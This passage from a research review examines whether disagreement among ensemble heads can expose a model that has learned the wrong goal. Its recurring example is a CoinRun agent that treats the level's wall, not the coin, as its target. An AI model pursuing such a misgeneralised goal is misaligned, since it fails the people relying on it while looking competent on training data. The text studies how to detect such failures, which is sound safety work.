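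*NeuroTrails* (2025) gives more mixed evidence on how much disagreement is useful. It trains a network with several sparse heads, and in its most accurate version the heads disagreed on 14.6% of test pictures. Members of an ordinary ensemble disagreed on 15.4%, and less accurate versions with more separate heads disagreed on up to 16.0%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes work on language models, which spread their probability over a huge number of possible next words. Its hypothesis is that this lets ensemble members satisfy a diversity objective by differing in ways that don't matter, so it applies the objective only to each member's top choice.

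*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes its own unfamiliar examples by blurring each training image with 30% probability. It then trains the heads to label the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones.

Artificial or hard training examples are easier to obtain than examples of an unknown shift, but they wouldn't help much in CoinRun. The coin is still beside the wall in a hard level full of monsters or an artificially blurred one, so two heads could disagree on these levels while both treating the wall as the goal.

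No training objective can make ensemble members disagree over a feature that their shared network doesn't represent. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the internal representation of their trained CoinRun agent leaves out the coin. If it does, new heads added to that agent can't learn to seek the coin. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method that relied on a fixed, pretrained network. Retraining the whole network, or training separate networks as D-BAT does, at least makes it possible to learn the missing feature.

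Larger models may reduce this problem without removing it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable error into a part that an ensemble's disagreement reveals and a hidden part, which includes mistakes all the members share. Across several families of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the revealed part by about 17% to 37% and the hidden part by about 32% to 53%, so disagreement revealed a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models. Members that shared more of their training before separating disagreed less, which is a disadvantage for heads or copies that start from one trained model.
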